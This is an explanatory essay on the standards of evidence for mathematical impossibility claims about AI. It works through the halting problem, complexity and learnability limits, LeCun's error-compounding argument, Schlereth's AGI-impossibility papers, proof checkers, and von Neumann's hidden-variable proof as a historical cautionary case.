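# Standards of evidence for formal impossibility claims about future AI

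## What is a formal impossibility claim about AI?

A formal impossibility claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim that real AI systems cannot do something, which its author presents as a consequence of an impossibility theorem. An impossibility theorem is a mathematical proof that no object or algorithm can meet a stated list of conditions. The best-known examples are Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems, about statements that a system of axioms can neither prove nor disprove, and Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. People who doubt that machines will ever match human beings cite such theorems, as do people who expect machines to surpass human beings and argue that nobody will be able to control them.

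A recent example is *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), which proves that an AI system that is accurate and trusted cannot reason at a human level. The paper defines these terms much more strictly than ordinary usage does, so the proof does not imply that reliable machines will always think less well than people. A system is accurate if, on every instance of a task, it either gives the right answer or abstains. A group of people trusts the system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. The system reasons at a human level only if it has some chance of solving each instance for which a person has a provably correct solution. Panigrahy and Sharan caution that looser definitions, under which all three properties might coexist, could still be useful in practice.

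Claims of this kind have four parts, and it is possible to accept one and reject the next:

- the theorem, which a proof settles;
- the formal model, meaning the mathematical object that the theorem is about and that stands in for a real system or task;
- the bridging assumptions, usually unproved and often unwritten, that the real system or task matches the formal model;
- the conclusion about real systems.

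Panigrahy and Sharan's proof is short and correct. Its formal model is a procedure that receives an instance of a task, such as a computer program to be checked for endless loops, and returns an answer or abstains. Applying the proof to a product that a laboratory might release requires two bridging assumptions: that the product must never err, and that "human-level" means matching people on every instance. Neither assumption fits the way people normally talk. A system that outperformed every mathematician but abstained on one peculiar program, built around the system's own code, would fail the definition, although nobody holds human experts to that standard.

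### The halting problem

The peculiar program, like many other constructions in this debate, is based on Turing's proof that no algorithm can solve the halting problem. The halting problem is the task of determining, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. *What AI Cannot Solve* (Zhang, 2026), an article on the foundations of cryptography, gives the proof in a few lines. A fuller version follows.

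1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect predictor. It receives the text of a program and an input, it always finishes, and its output, either "stops" or "runs forever", is always correct.
2. Build a new program around the predictor and name it Contrary. Contrary receives the text of some program and runs the predictor to find out what that program would do with its own text as input. If the predictor's output is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the output is "runs forever", Contrary stops.
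3. Give Contrary its own text. If the predictor's output is "stops", Contrary loops forever and the output was wrong. If the output is "runs forever", Contrary stops and the output was wrong again.
4. The predictor therefore fails on at least one case, which contradicts the supposition. No perfect predictor exists.

The contradiction does not depend on the predictor's speed or sophistication. As Zhang observes, more computing power cannot remove it, and the result covers any AI whose training, reasoning and tools consist of algorithms.

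Turing proved that no single algorithm can always finish and correctly determine, for every program, whether it will halt. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. Many individual cases can still be answered correctly. For example, simple software can recognise that a program that prints one word and ends will halt, and that a program whose only instruction is to repeat that instruction will not. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026), a paper in mathematical physics, explains that running a program can reveal that it halts, but a program that is still running might halt later or never, however long one has waited.

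For every predictor there is a program that it gets wrong, but no single program defeats every predictor. This is because, for any given program and input, one of two trivial algorithms is correct, either the one that always outputs "stops" or the one that always outputs "runs forever", though it may be hard to know which. Contrary defeats the predictor inside it, but a different predictor may classify that same program correctly. Defeating that predictor takes a new Contrary built around it.

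Popular accounts tend to overlook this. Ewert (2024) argued in *Programmer*, a book chapter excerpt on the website Mind Matters, that people can only devise halting detectors weaker than the ones in their own minds. The site's introduction gave the theorem as "No computer knows when another computer will halt, though humans do." The first half is false of a great many programs, and Turing did not prove the second half, since his proof does not mention people. InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence", 2026), a Ukrainian news article, presented the halting problem as a refutation of the "technological singularity", in the sense of self-teaching machines eventually solving any problem. Turing's proof rules out a machine that solves every problem, but it does not rule out one that does everything people do, only better.

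Panigrahy and Sharan changed one detail of the construction by letting the system output "don't know". A program can be written to run the system on the program's own code and halt only if the verdict is "does not halt". An accurate system cannot give that verdict, because the program would then halt. It cannot answer "halts" either, because the program would then run forever. So it outputs "don't know", and the program never halts. Anyone who assumes that the system is accurate can follow this argument and so knows the answer that the system cannot give. Their proof depends on that assumption, so it fails if the system is inaccurate.

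They also proved a version for limited time, which shows that the effect does not depend entirely on infinity. For any time limit *T*, there is a program that can be proved not to halt within *T* steps by a short proof whose length does not grow with *T*. An accurate system must still abstain on this program unless the system itself runs for nearly *T* steps.

### Too slow, too hard in the worst case, or impossible to learn

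Undecidability can occur in problems that look nothing like programs. Zhang gives the example of deciding whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. The equation 3*x* + 6*y* = 1 has none, because the left side is always a multiple of 3. But no algorithm can decide this for all polynomial equations, since mathematicians have shown how to encode the halting of any program in such an equation. Most tasks that people want from AI don't face this barrier. They have a finite number of possible answers, so a computer could in principle try them all, and any obstacle would be the time this takes.

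A problem is intractable if it is solvable in principle, but only with resources that grow too fast to be usable as inputs get larger. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a number of cities. A Russian-language news article, *Невозможность создания абсолютно безопасного ИИ доказана математически* ("The impossibility of creating absolutely safe AI is proved mathematically"), calculates how long it would take to try every order. Ten cities take a fraction of a second. Twenty cities have about 2.4 quintillion orders and would take 77 years, and thirty cities would take 8.4 quadrillion years. The article wrongly attributes the last figure to the fastest computer in existence, when the arithmetic corresponds to a billion orders a second, but even a machine a million times faster would need 8.4 billion years. These times are for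 one crude method, however. Much better methods exist, and showing that one algorithm is slow does not prove that every algorithm is.

Theorists sort problems into classes so that they can make claims about every algorithm. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Whether a road map offers any route from one town to another is in P. The class NP contains the problems for which a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check fast. Whether there is a round trip through every town on a map that is shorter than 500 kilometres is in NP, because anyone who has such a trip can prove it by adding up the distances. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for everything in NP, and the travelling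 salesman's problem is NP-hard. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, which would mean that every problem whose "yes" answers can be checked fast can also be solved fast. Nearly all specialists believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it, so any theorem that an NP-hard task has no fast algorithm is conditional on P and NP being different.

Hardness in this sense also concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest inputs that a problem allows, and these can be much harder than typical inputs. Factoring whole numbers is an example. (It is believed to be hard, though nobody has shown that it is NP-hard.) Half of all whole numbers are even, so the last digit is enough to show that 2 is a factor. The difficult inputs are products of two large primes, which cryptographers have to choose on purpose. Multiplying 101 by 103 is easy, but recovering the two from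 10,403 takes longer, and with primes of several hundred digits the difference is large enough to protect bank transfers. Zhang, who wants to build codes on undecidable problems, notes that the absence of a general solver does not establish the security of the particular instances that a code uses. That requires hardness on the distribution of those instances, meaning the pattern of probabilities from which they come. Similarly, anyone who cites a worst-case theorem against AI needs a further argument to show that the inputs an AI system will meet are among the hard ones.

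Learnability, as distinct from speed, concerns whether a task can be learned from a feasible amount of data and computation. Its standard mathematical treatment goes back to 1984, when the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced what theorists call "probably approximately correct" learning. The learner sees examples from some distribution and must, with high probability, find a rule that is wrong on only a small share of further examples from the same distribution.

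Suppose the hidden rule is a cutoff, with numbers at or above it labelled "yes" and numbers below it "no". A learner can guess that the cutoff is the smallest "yes" number it has seen. It then errs only on numbers between the true cutoff and its guess. The chance that this gap contains more than 5 per cent of the distribution is at most 0.95 to the power of the number of examples, which is less than 1 per cent for 90 examples. So 90 examples are enough to be 99 per cent sure of a rule that is at least 95 per cent right.

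If we replace the cutoff with a table that assigns the result of a coin flip to each of the roughly one million strings of twenty zeros and ones, a computer can still look up any entry quickly. But the entries are independent, so a learner that has seen a thousand of them can only guess the rest. For practical purposes, it cannot learn the task from examples. Human language and reasoning are clearly not cutoffs, and they are not tables of coin flips either. A theorem about what machines can learn has to specify which kind of task it covers.

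### Sorting the sceptics' arguments

With these distinctions, we can sort arguments written in ordinary prose. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, did this for autoregressive language models, which produce text piece by piece, each piece conditioned on what came before. Guerzhoy distinguishes five things that a sceptic might mean.

| Type of argument | What the sceptic asserts about human-level language | An argument that Guerzhoy places here |
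|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No algorithm can produce it. | The physicist Roger Penrose's case from Gödel's theorems, in its direct form |
| Intractable | Algorithms can produce it, but none within usable time. | The philosopher Jerry Fodor's point that thought seems to require solving the "frame problem", which is intractable in general |
| Unlearnable | Efficient algorithms exist, but a language model cannot acquire one from a feasible amount of data. | The "Ingenia Theorem" of Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) |
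| Not representable | A language model lacks the capacity to encode any such algorithm. | The "stochastic parrots" comparison of language models with simple word-sequence statistics |
| Category error | Producing language is not a computational process in the first place. | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's argument that text alone cannot teach meaning |

How many systems an impossibility argument covers depends on its type. If human-level language were uncomputable, no computer of any design could produce it, whereas a limit on representation applies only to a particular architecture. For example, the word-sequence statistics in the parrot comparison are n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. Such a model provably cannot add two whole numbers of arbitrary length, but this result doesn't apply to systems that work differently, such as large neural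 networks. "Universal approximation" theorems suggest that big enough networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms. Guerzhoy therefore moves many arguments that sound like claims about capacity into the unlearnable row, including the argument that language models lack a "world model", an internal representation of how the world behaves. A big enough network could presumably contain a world model, so the dispute is over whether training on text would produce one.

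Guerzhoy also distinguishes two strengths of claim within the computability and intractability types: that machines cannot do something, and that they may be unable to do it. The first requires a proof, while the second is a conjecture or an intuition, which may be perfectly reasonable and which evidence can make more or less plausible. For example, the publisher of *Turing's Mistake*, a book by the computer scientist Peter J. Denning, announced it under the headline *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*. Denning disputes the belief that human intelligence can exist without a body. Considerations of that sort can support a claim that includes "may", but they are not enough to support the same claim without it.

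Hardly anyone has met this standard. Guerzhoy found that even the arguments that can be stated in precise mathematics are far from being proved, usually because cognitive science doesn't yet describe human abilities exactly enough to prove theorems about them, or because the available results cover the worst case but not the average case. The arguments about intractability and learnability also depend on P ≠ NP or related conjectures. The taxonomy itself is somewhat loose. Guerzhoy has to interpret what informal writers meant, acknowledges that this loses nuance, and places some writers, including Noam Chomsky, under several types.

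*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) is the most convenient catalogue of the theorems. It lists more than forty results from logic, control theory, economics, ethics and AI safety, grouped by the mechanism that produces the impossibility. The mechanisms are the limits of deduction (as in the halting problem), different causes that leave identical data, finite experience that fits many theories, trade-offs between several goods, and computations that would take too long. A column records whether each theorem has been proved, but it does not cover the bridging assumptions. Notes in the column qualify some of the entries. The "law of requisite variety", which limits what a controller can achieve, counts as proved "under perfect information and infinite speed". The unpredictability of superhuman AI is marked as proved but lacking rigour, with the query "definition of superhuman?"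 The uncontrollability of AI is listed as holding "under degenerate conditions". Yampolskiy is among the best-known proponents of the view that advanced AI cannot be controlled, so these reservations about results on that side, including some of his own, carry weight. Brcic and Yampolskiy also concede that some theorems are too specific or have implicit assumptions that limit their application.

### Which premise to give up

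Physicists have longer experience with this difficulty, because they too use theorems, called no-go theorems, to argue that something in the real world is impossible. In *No-Go Theorems*, the philosopher of science Dardashti (2021) identifies five elements of such results. The first is a goal *G*, which the theorem supposedly rules out. The derivation uses physical assumptions *P* and mathematical structures *M* that represent them, and takes place within a framework *F*, such as a particular theory. Sometimes there are also background assumptions *B*, which are not used in the derivation but which its result may contradict. A no-go result exists when what follows from *P*, *M* and *F* is inconsistent with *G* or *B*.

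Dardashti's main example is a theorem that Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula published in 1967. Physicists at the time worked with external symmetries, which concern space and time, and internal symmetries, which concern other properties of particles and let them treat the proton and the neutron as two states of one thing. Many hoped to merge the two kinds of symmetry into a single structure, partly to explain why the proton and the neutron differ slightly in mass. Coleman and Mandula proved that under five stated conditions this is impossible because the two kinds must stay independent of each other, and work on the problem largely stopped.

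Between 1971 and 1974 three groups merged the symmetries anyway, in what physicists now call supersymmetry. None was trying to get round the theorem, and their original papers do not cite it. They represented symmetries by graded Lie algebras, a generalisation of the Lie algebras that Coleman and Mandula used, which mathematicians had known since the mid-1950s. The theorem is still true, but it assumes that symmetries form an ordinary Lie algebra. That assumption was not among the five conditions because nobody had thought of it as a condition.

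The logic behind this is elementary. If *P*, *M*, *F*, *G* and *B* together produce a contradiction, then at least one of them is false:

¬*P* ∨ ¬*M* ∨ ¬*F* ∨ ¬*G* ∨ ¬*B*

The derivation does not show which element is false. To conclude that *G* is the false one, a person must be more certain of all the others, and that certainty has to come from outside the theorem. Dardashti also explains why people reject *G* so readily. The goal is by definition something nobody has achieved yet, while the other elements look like established science. In arguments about AI, the future capability takes the place of *G*, and the formal model (Dardashti's *M* and *F*) and the bridging assumptions (roughly *P*) look like neutral technical groundwork by comparison.

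Dardashti recommends first treating a no-go theorem as a list of premises to weaken. Weakening a premise either makes the goal reachable, as with supersymmetry, or produces a new contradiction, which strengthens the case for real impossibility. Panigrahy and Sharan did some of this with their own result by requiring calibration instead of perfect accuracy. When a calibrated system outputs "halts" with some probability, the true probability that the program halts must lie within 0.25 of it. The contradiction came back. For any calibrated system that always finishes its own run, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 and on which the system always abstains. So tolerating a moderate amount of error, at least in this form, does not avoid the impossibility. The other premise to weaken is that a human-level system must match people on every instance. Weakening this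 one avoids the impossibility much more easily, because Panigrahy and Sharan place no limit on how many other instances an accurate and trusted system can solve.

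## When is a cited theorem a proof, and when is it an analogy?

Weakening a premise, as Panigrahy and Sharan did, is possible only when someone has written the premises down. Much of the mathematics that people cite about AI comes without such a list. Writers may cite a theorem because its conditions hold for the system under discussion, because they hold for something simpler, or because the theorem is famous and its lesson seems to fit. These citations can look the same, so the table ranks them from strongest to weakest support for a claim about real systems.

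| Kind of support | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| A theorem whose conditions real systems demonstrably meet | Somebody has checked each condition against the actual system. |
| A theorem that rests on an unproved conjecture | The statement contains "if" or "assuming", often followed by P ≠ NP. |
| A theorem about an idealised model, with an informal bridge | The proof is complete, but only ordinary prose connects the model with real systems. |
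| A resemblance to a famous theorem | No derivation leads from the famous theorem to the new claim. |
| A calculation whose inputs are guesses | The formula is correct, but nobody has measured the numbers that go into it. |

An argument that combines several of these is only as strong as the weakest one it needs. The order of the last two rows is debatable. A calculation with guessed inputs comes last because it can produce almost any answer, but it is also the easiest to improve, because somebody can measure the inputs. Strengthening a resemblance requires a new proof.

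### From checked conditions to famous names

Theorems that real systems demonstrably satisfy tend to make modest claims. One concerns speculative sampling, a way to speed up a large language model. A small, fast model drafts several tokens (words or pieces of words), and the large model scores them all in one pass, which is quicker than generating them one at a time. A rule for accepting or replacing the drafted tokens then makes the output follow exactly the large model's probabilities.

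Suppose the large model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, while the small model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The rule always accepts a drafted "no", and accepts a drafted "yes" two times in three (0.6 divided by 0.9). Accepted drafts therefore produce "yes" 60 per cent of the time and "no" 10 per cent. The remaining 30 per cent of the time, the system discards the draft and outputs "no", the token to which the small model gives too little probability. This brings the total for "no" to 40 per cent.

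Nobody can therefore tell from the text alone whether a company used the shortcut, which is an impossibility claim about real software. One condition is that both models use the same finite vocabulary, which anyone with access to them can check. In *AutoAssumption*, Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write computer-checked proofs for 26 algorithms of this family. The proofs established exactness for eight published algorithms, including five whose exactness had been asserted but not proved. A small gap remains between the proofs and real software, because chips round numbers and exactness is defined for unrounded probabilities.

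The theorem that no fast algorithm always finds the shortest round trip through a set of cities is weaker, because it holds only if P ≠ NP. Nearly all specialists believe that P ≠ NP, so this condition usually weakens an argument only slightly. Guerzhoy describes a case in which it matters more. Suppose somebody derives from P ≠ NP that no physical process could feasibly produce beings with human-level language. Since such beings exist, anyone who accepts the derivation and regards evolution as an ordinary physical process must believe either that P = NP or that people are the result of an exponentially unlikely accident. Guerzhoy finds P = NP easier to believe, but a mistake in the derivation would be more likely than either.

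The theorem in *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) is about an idealised model. The paper defines AGI by axioms, relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over those tasks, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. It proves that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can make a system stop counting as AGI. A simple pass mark is enough to produce this effect. If a system needs an average of 90 per cent and scores exactly 90, moving a thousandth of the weight from tasks it passes to tasks it fails lowers its score to 89.9. People would lose their general intelligence in the same way under this definition. The mathematics is sound, but the system behaves exactly as before, and only an informal argument can show that the change of label matters.

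Many papers on AI mention Gödel, but the mention alone is little indication of how their results relate to his. Karpowicz (2025) is unusually clear about this in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, calling the comparison with Gödel's incompleteness theorems a "historical analogy for orientation" and stating that the paper's results are neither reductions to those theorems nor corollaries of them. A reduction would be a construction showing that anyone who could do the new thing could also do something already proved impossible. One example is the encoding of the halting problem in polynomial equations. If a paper on AI cites Gödel or Turing without such a construction, the cited theorem adds no evidence for the paper's claim.

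### LeCun's argument that errors compound

The best-known calculation with guessed inputs comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who considers today's language models "doomed". According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he said of large language models, "They cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc. They are not controllable." His argument concerns autoregressive generation, in which a model produces text one token at a time. The online essay *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* explains that the model applies the same function to the text so far at every step and carries no hidden state from one step to the next.

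LeCun pictures the possible continuations of a text as a tree, some of whose branches are correct answers. At each step there is a probability *e* that the new token leaves the correct part of the tree. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* = 0.01 and *n* = 500, this is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. More training can reduce *e*, but LeCun holds that it cannot make *e* zero. For any constant *e* above zero, the result approaches zero as answers get longer.

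Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that errors are independent and that the system cannot recover from them. Suppose a system makes an error on 1 per cent of tokens, as before, but catches and repairs 99 per cent of its errors. Only one token in 10,000 then leaves an unrepaired error, so the chance that a 500-token answer contains none is 0.9999 to the power of 500, or about 95 per cent. The following table repeats the calculation for other repair rates and longer answers.

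| Share of errors repaired | Chance that 500 tokens end up error-free | Chance that 5,000 tokens end up error-free |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | practically zero |
| 50% | 8% | practically zero |
| 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

The initial error rate is 1 per cent in every row, so the assumption about repair determines the conclusion. Repair violates independence, because what the system writes at one step then depends on an earlier mistake. The model receives the whole text so far as input at each step, so any earlier mistakes are in its input, where it could detect them.

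Errors can also depend on one another even if none are repaired. A model with the original calculation's error rate of 1 per cent per token could still get 99 answers in 100 completely right, if every token in the hundredth were wrong.

A defender of the formula could reply that *e* should count only errors that are never corrected. That makes the formula much harder to fault, but then nobody knows how large *e* is or whether it stays constant. The obvious way to find out is to measure how often finished answers are right, which is what the formula was supposed to predict. For example, if a system gets half of its 5,000-token answers right, a constant *e* would have to be about 0.00014, or one uncorrected error in about 7,200 tokens.

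*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun acknowledged that his argument's assumption of independent errors is a strong one, and the interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether the process might correct itself. Results since then favour Fridman's suggestion, or at least a very small per-token error rate *e*. The Decoder, a news site, reported a debate in which LeCun's opponent pointed out that current models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. A solution is a long chain of steps that one uncorrected mistake can ruin, so the models cannot be making a fatal error on every hundredth token, at least for this kind of work.

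A weaker version of the argument still holds. If errors that escape repair occur at a constant rate, sufficiently long answers will nearly always contain one. The right-hand column of the table shows how a repair rate that is ample for 500 tokens becomes mediocre for 5,000. To avoid this, a system has to lower the rate of unrepaired errors as its answers grow, for example by checking the finished work as a whole and starting again when it finds a fault. Whether it can do so depends on the system and the task, and can't be determined from the formula.

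### Schlereth's Infinite Choice Barrier

Schlereth (2025) makes a more ambitious claim in a series of papers on what they call the Infinite Choice Barrier, namely that AGI is mathematically impossible. Schlereth defines AGI as an algorithmic system that performs all cognitive tasks at or above the human level. A condensed version of the argument uses four ingredients:

- a space *X* of decision problems, "irreducibly infinite" in the sense that no algorithm can list its members;
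- the best possible answer, Φ(*x*), to each problem *x*;
- a policy π, meaning an algorithm that always finishes and gives an answer π(*x*);
- a loss function, described as "semantically non-trivial", that measures how far π(*x*) is from Φ(*x*).

The theorem is that for any ε above zero, there is a problem on which the policy's loss is at least ε. It is about the best possible answers, while the definition of AGI required only human-level ones.

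Schlereth's proof relies on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs do, then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. Schlereth observes that "staying within ε of the best answer on every problem" is such a property, and concludes that no algorithm can have it. This does not follow, because Rice's theorem limits programs that classify other programs, not the programs being classified. For example, printing "hello" whatever the input is also such a property. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it does this, but it is easy to write a program that does.

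Rice's theorem applies only if at least one program has the property in question. (If none did, an algorithm could decide the matter by always answering "no".) Using the theorem here therefore assumes that a near-perfect policy exists, which the argument is meant to rule out. The impossibility theorem itself is also false as stated. If the best answer to every problem in *X* is "yes", a one-line program that always outputs "yes" has no loss on any of them, even if *X* is infinite.

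Schlereth's second support is Claude Shannon's information theory. Shannon's entropy measures uncertainty by adding up −*p* log *p* over all possible outcomes, where *p* is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Schlereth argues that in areas such as social life and radical innovation, probabilities have "heavy tails", meaning that extreme outcomes remain fairly likely. Schlereth claims that these probabilities fall off like *x*^−α, with α no greater than 1, so that entropy becomes infinite and further information never brings the system closer to an answer.

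Taken literally, such numbers are not probabilities, because over an unlimited range they add up to infinity instead of 1. A more charitable reading is that α describes how fast the chance of exceeding *x* falls. The average is then indeed infinite when α is 1 or less, but the entropy is finite. For example, if the probability of each positive whole number *x* is proportional to 1/*x*², the average is infinite but the entropy is about 2.4 bits, less than that of one roll of a fair die. Some distributions do have infinite entropy, but an infinite average does not guarantee it.

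Schlereth presented the entropy paper on Hacker News in June 2025. One reader objected that equating changes of conceptual frame with rising entropy is "a metaphor, not a theorem". Schlereth replied that the paper extends Shannon's formalism to "semantic spaces", in which the set of symbols is unstable. But Shannon's results assume a fixed set of outcomes, so they do not support an extension that drops this assumption.

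Schlereth uses Gödel mainly as a parallel, presenting the barrier as doing for general intelligence what Gödel did for logic. The closest Schlereth comes to a derivation uses a related theorem, which Gregory Chaitin proved about Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and a string is incompressible if no such program is much shorter than the string. In July 2025, in another thread reproduced on frontpage, Schlereth announced a paper as showing that many problems involving social meaning are incompressible and that no algorithm can therefore learn them. But Chaitin proved that any given consistent system of axioms has a limit such that the system cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it. Nobody working from those axioms could therefore prove the incompressibility Schlereth needs for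 a sufficiently long record of human affairs.

The most damaging objection in the July thread was that human-level AI does not have to find the optimal answer to every problem. If it did, the reader noted, there would be many trivial ways to prove it impossible. The halting problem alone would be enough, and people would not meet the requirement either.

Readers in both threads also asked why the argument does not apply to human beings, whose brains obey the same physical laws as computers. Schlereth argues that people have changed their conceptual frames many times, as Einstein did by giving up absolute time, and that they cannot have done so algorithmically. This assumes the point in dispute. If brains work algorithmically, Einstein is an example of an algorithm changing its frame. Schlereth also argues that a system with a finite set of symbols cannot form a concept outside that set, but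 this fails too, because Einstein introduced relative time in ordinary German and familiar mathematical notation.

In one of Schlereth's illustrations, an AI has to answer a wife's question about whether she has gained weight. It weighs honesty against tact, then considers the history of the relationship, and keeps finding new factors without ever answering. A reader in the June thread complained that Schlereth had imagined this system instead of trying a real one, since "ChatGPT just gives an answer". The illustration also contradicts the theorem's assumption that the policy always finishes.

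Schlereth's argument as a whole is an analogy to famous theorems. Rice, Shannon and Chaitin proved the results Schlereth cites them for, but the steps from those results to AGI are missing or wrong.

### What a proof checker certifies

In 2026, Schlereth also published a formalisation and described it as machine-verified in Coq. Coq and Lean are proof assistants, programs that check proofs written in a formal language. A user enters definitions, premises and a conclusion, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules of its logic. If it accepts a complete proof, the conclusion follows from the premises. Readers then don't have to worry about errors in the steps, or about whether a professor, an amateur or an AI system wrote the proof.

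A proof checker cannot test whether the premises are true of the world, or whether a definition captures what people mean by a word. Anyone can define an "AGI" as an algorithm that solves the halting problem and then prove in Lean that no AGI exists. The proof would be as sound as Turing's but would have no bearing on the systems that laboratories are trying to build. An author can also enter the disputed claim as an axiom, and the checker will accept whatever follows from it. Both Coq and Lean have a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on. A reader should examine those axioms and the definitions first, since the checker has already verified the steps from them to the theorem.

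Forster (2021), a machine-checked account of computability in Coq that includes Rice's theorem, shows how to report such premises. It explicitly assumes one new axiom, which lets it treat all functions as computable without defining a model of computation. Kirst (2022), in *Mechanised Metamathematics*, used Coq to investigate undecidability and incompleteness theorems for first-order logic, a standard formal language for mathematics. Such work makes the classical theorems even more secure, but doubt about those theorems was never the problem in arguments about AI.

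Formalisation can still help by exposing gaps in an argument. A proof checker would reject the step from "no algorithm can decide which policies are near-perfect" to "no policy is near-perfect" unless the author supplied a further premise. Readers could then dispute that premise instead of searching for it in 47 pages of prose.

Showing that a checked theorem applies to a real program takes additional work, and Sadalski and colleagues did some of it. Before writing a proof, their agents confirm that the code is the version that produced the recorded test scores. A separate test then checks that the proof document accounts for every line of the program's logic, so that the theorem is about the software itself and not a simplified version of it. How well the software performs still has to be tested by experiment. In one series of trials, the agents looked for better ways to shrink the memory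 in which a language model stores the text it has read. Variants had to pass the Lean check before the agents measured their performance, and several that passed did not beat the best score so far.

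## How did earlier impossibility claims turn out?

A computer can check the steps of a proof, but people still have to work out what the proof covers, and they have often made mistakes about this. Well-documented examples come from quantum physics, neural networks, machine translation and the study of how children learn language. The argument about machine translation was presented as a demonstration but had no theorem. Each of the other three examples involved a theorem that is still valid.

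### Von Neumann and hidden variables

Quantum mechanics usually predicts only how probable each result of a measurement is. Two electrons that the theory describes identically can give different results in the same experiment. Albert Einstein and others suspected that the description was incomplete, and that further facts about each electron, known as hidden variables, determine what it will do. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a book that gave quantum mechanics a rigorous foundation and included a proof about whether hidden variables were possible.

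In quantum mechanics, a mathematical object called an operator represents each measurable quantity and determines which values a measurement can give. Von Neumann assumed that the operator for the sum of two quantities is the sum of their operators. He also assumed that averages add up. If *R* and *S* are quantities and Exp stands for the average over a large group of systems, then

Exp(*R* + *S*) = Exp(*R*) + Exp(*S*)

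even if nobody can measure *R* and *S* at the same time. From these and some milder assumptions he derived the standard quantum formula for averages. The formula implies that no group of systems exists in which every quantity has a fixed value. But if hidden variables determined all results, systems with identical hidden variables would form exactly such a group.

The physicist John Bell made the best-known objection in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics* (1966). He illustrated it with spin, a property of electrons that a magnet can measure along any direction. In suitable units, a measurement along one direction, *x*, always gives +1 or −1, and so does a measurement along a perpendicular direction, *y*. Physicists can also measure the quantity that quantum mechanics treats as the sum of the two, using a magnet that points halfway between *x* and *y*. The result is always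 +1.41 or −1.41 (the square root of 2). If hidden variables fix all three values for a single electron, the average of each over identical electrons is just the fixed value. Von Neumann's rule then requires two numbers that are each +1 or −1 to add up to +1.41 or −1.41, which is impossible because they can only add up to −2, 0 or 2.

Bell's reply was that nobody has a reason to impose the rule on single electrons. Quantum mechanics predicts averages over many electrons, and only those averages have to add up. To prove the point he built a small hidden-variable theory that works. Each electron carries a hidden number λ, spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. For electrons prepared with their spin pointing halfway between *x* and *y*, his rule gives these results:

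| Hidden number λ | Share of electrons | Result along *x* | Result along *y* | Result for the "sum" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to −0.354 | 14.6% | −1 | −1 | 1.414 |
| −0.354 to 0.5 | 85.4% | +1 | +1 | 1.414 |
| Average over all electrons | | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1.414 |

The last result is not the sum of the other two in either group of electrons. The averages still add up, and they agree with quantum mechanics.

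By the time Bell published this, physicists had been citing the proof for a generation. In *On the Impossible Pilot Wave*, Bell (1982) recalled learning of it as a student from a 1949 book by Max Born, one of the founders of quantum mechanics. Von Neumann's own book was then available only in German. Born wrote that "no concealed parameters can be introduced" to make the theory deterministic. Born then made the much weaker claim that a future deterministic theory would have to be essentially different from the present one, but Bell put the question aside. In 1963 two other physicists still called the proof an "early and rather decisive answer". A 1972 article was titled *Why It Is Impossible to Introduce Hidden Parameters into Quantum Mechanics*, though one of its sections offered a proof without the disputed additivity rule.

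A working counterexample had existed since 1952, when David Bohm published a theory in which particles always have definite positions and a wave guides their motion. It reproduces the predictions of non-relativistic quantum mechanics, and its only source of chance is the particles' unknown starting positions. Louis de Broglie had proposed the basic idea in 1927, five years before von Neumann's book.

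The logical objection was also older than Bell's paper. The philosopher Grete Hermann wrote in 1935 that von Neumann's proof "stands or falls" with the additivity of averages. She pointed out that he had justified this rule only for groups of systems that share a quantum description. If a newly discovered feature divided such a group into subgroups, the rule might fail within each of them. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, found that leading members of the dominant school of physicists took Hermann seriously, although later writers often said the school had ignored her to protect its own interpretation. Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker read her 1933 manuscript, and von Weizsäcker conceded to her that the mathematics alone could not exclude a deterministic extension. Few other physicists read her essay, which appeared in a philosophical series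 and ended with her conclusion that nobody needed to look for hidden variables anyway.

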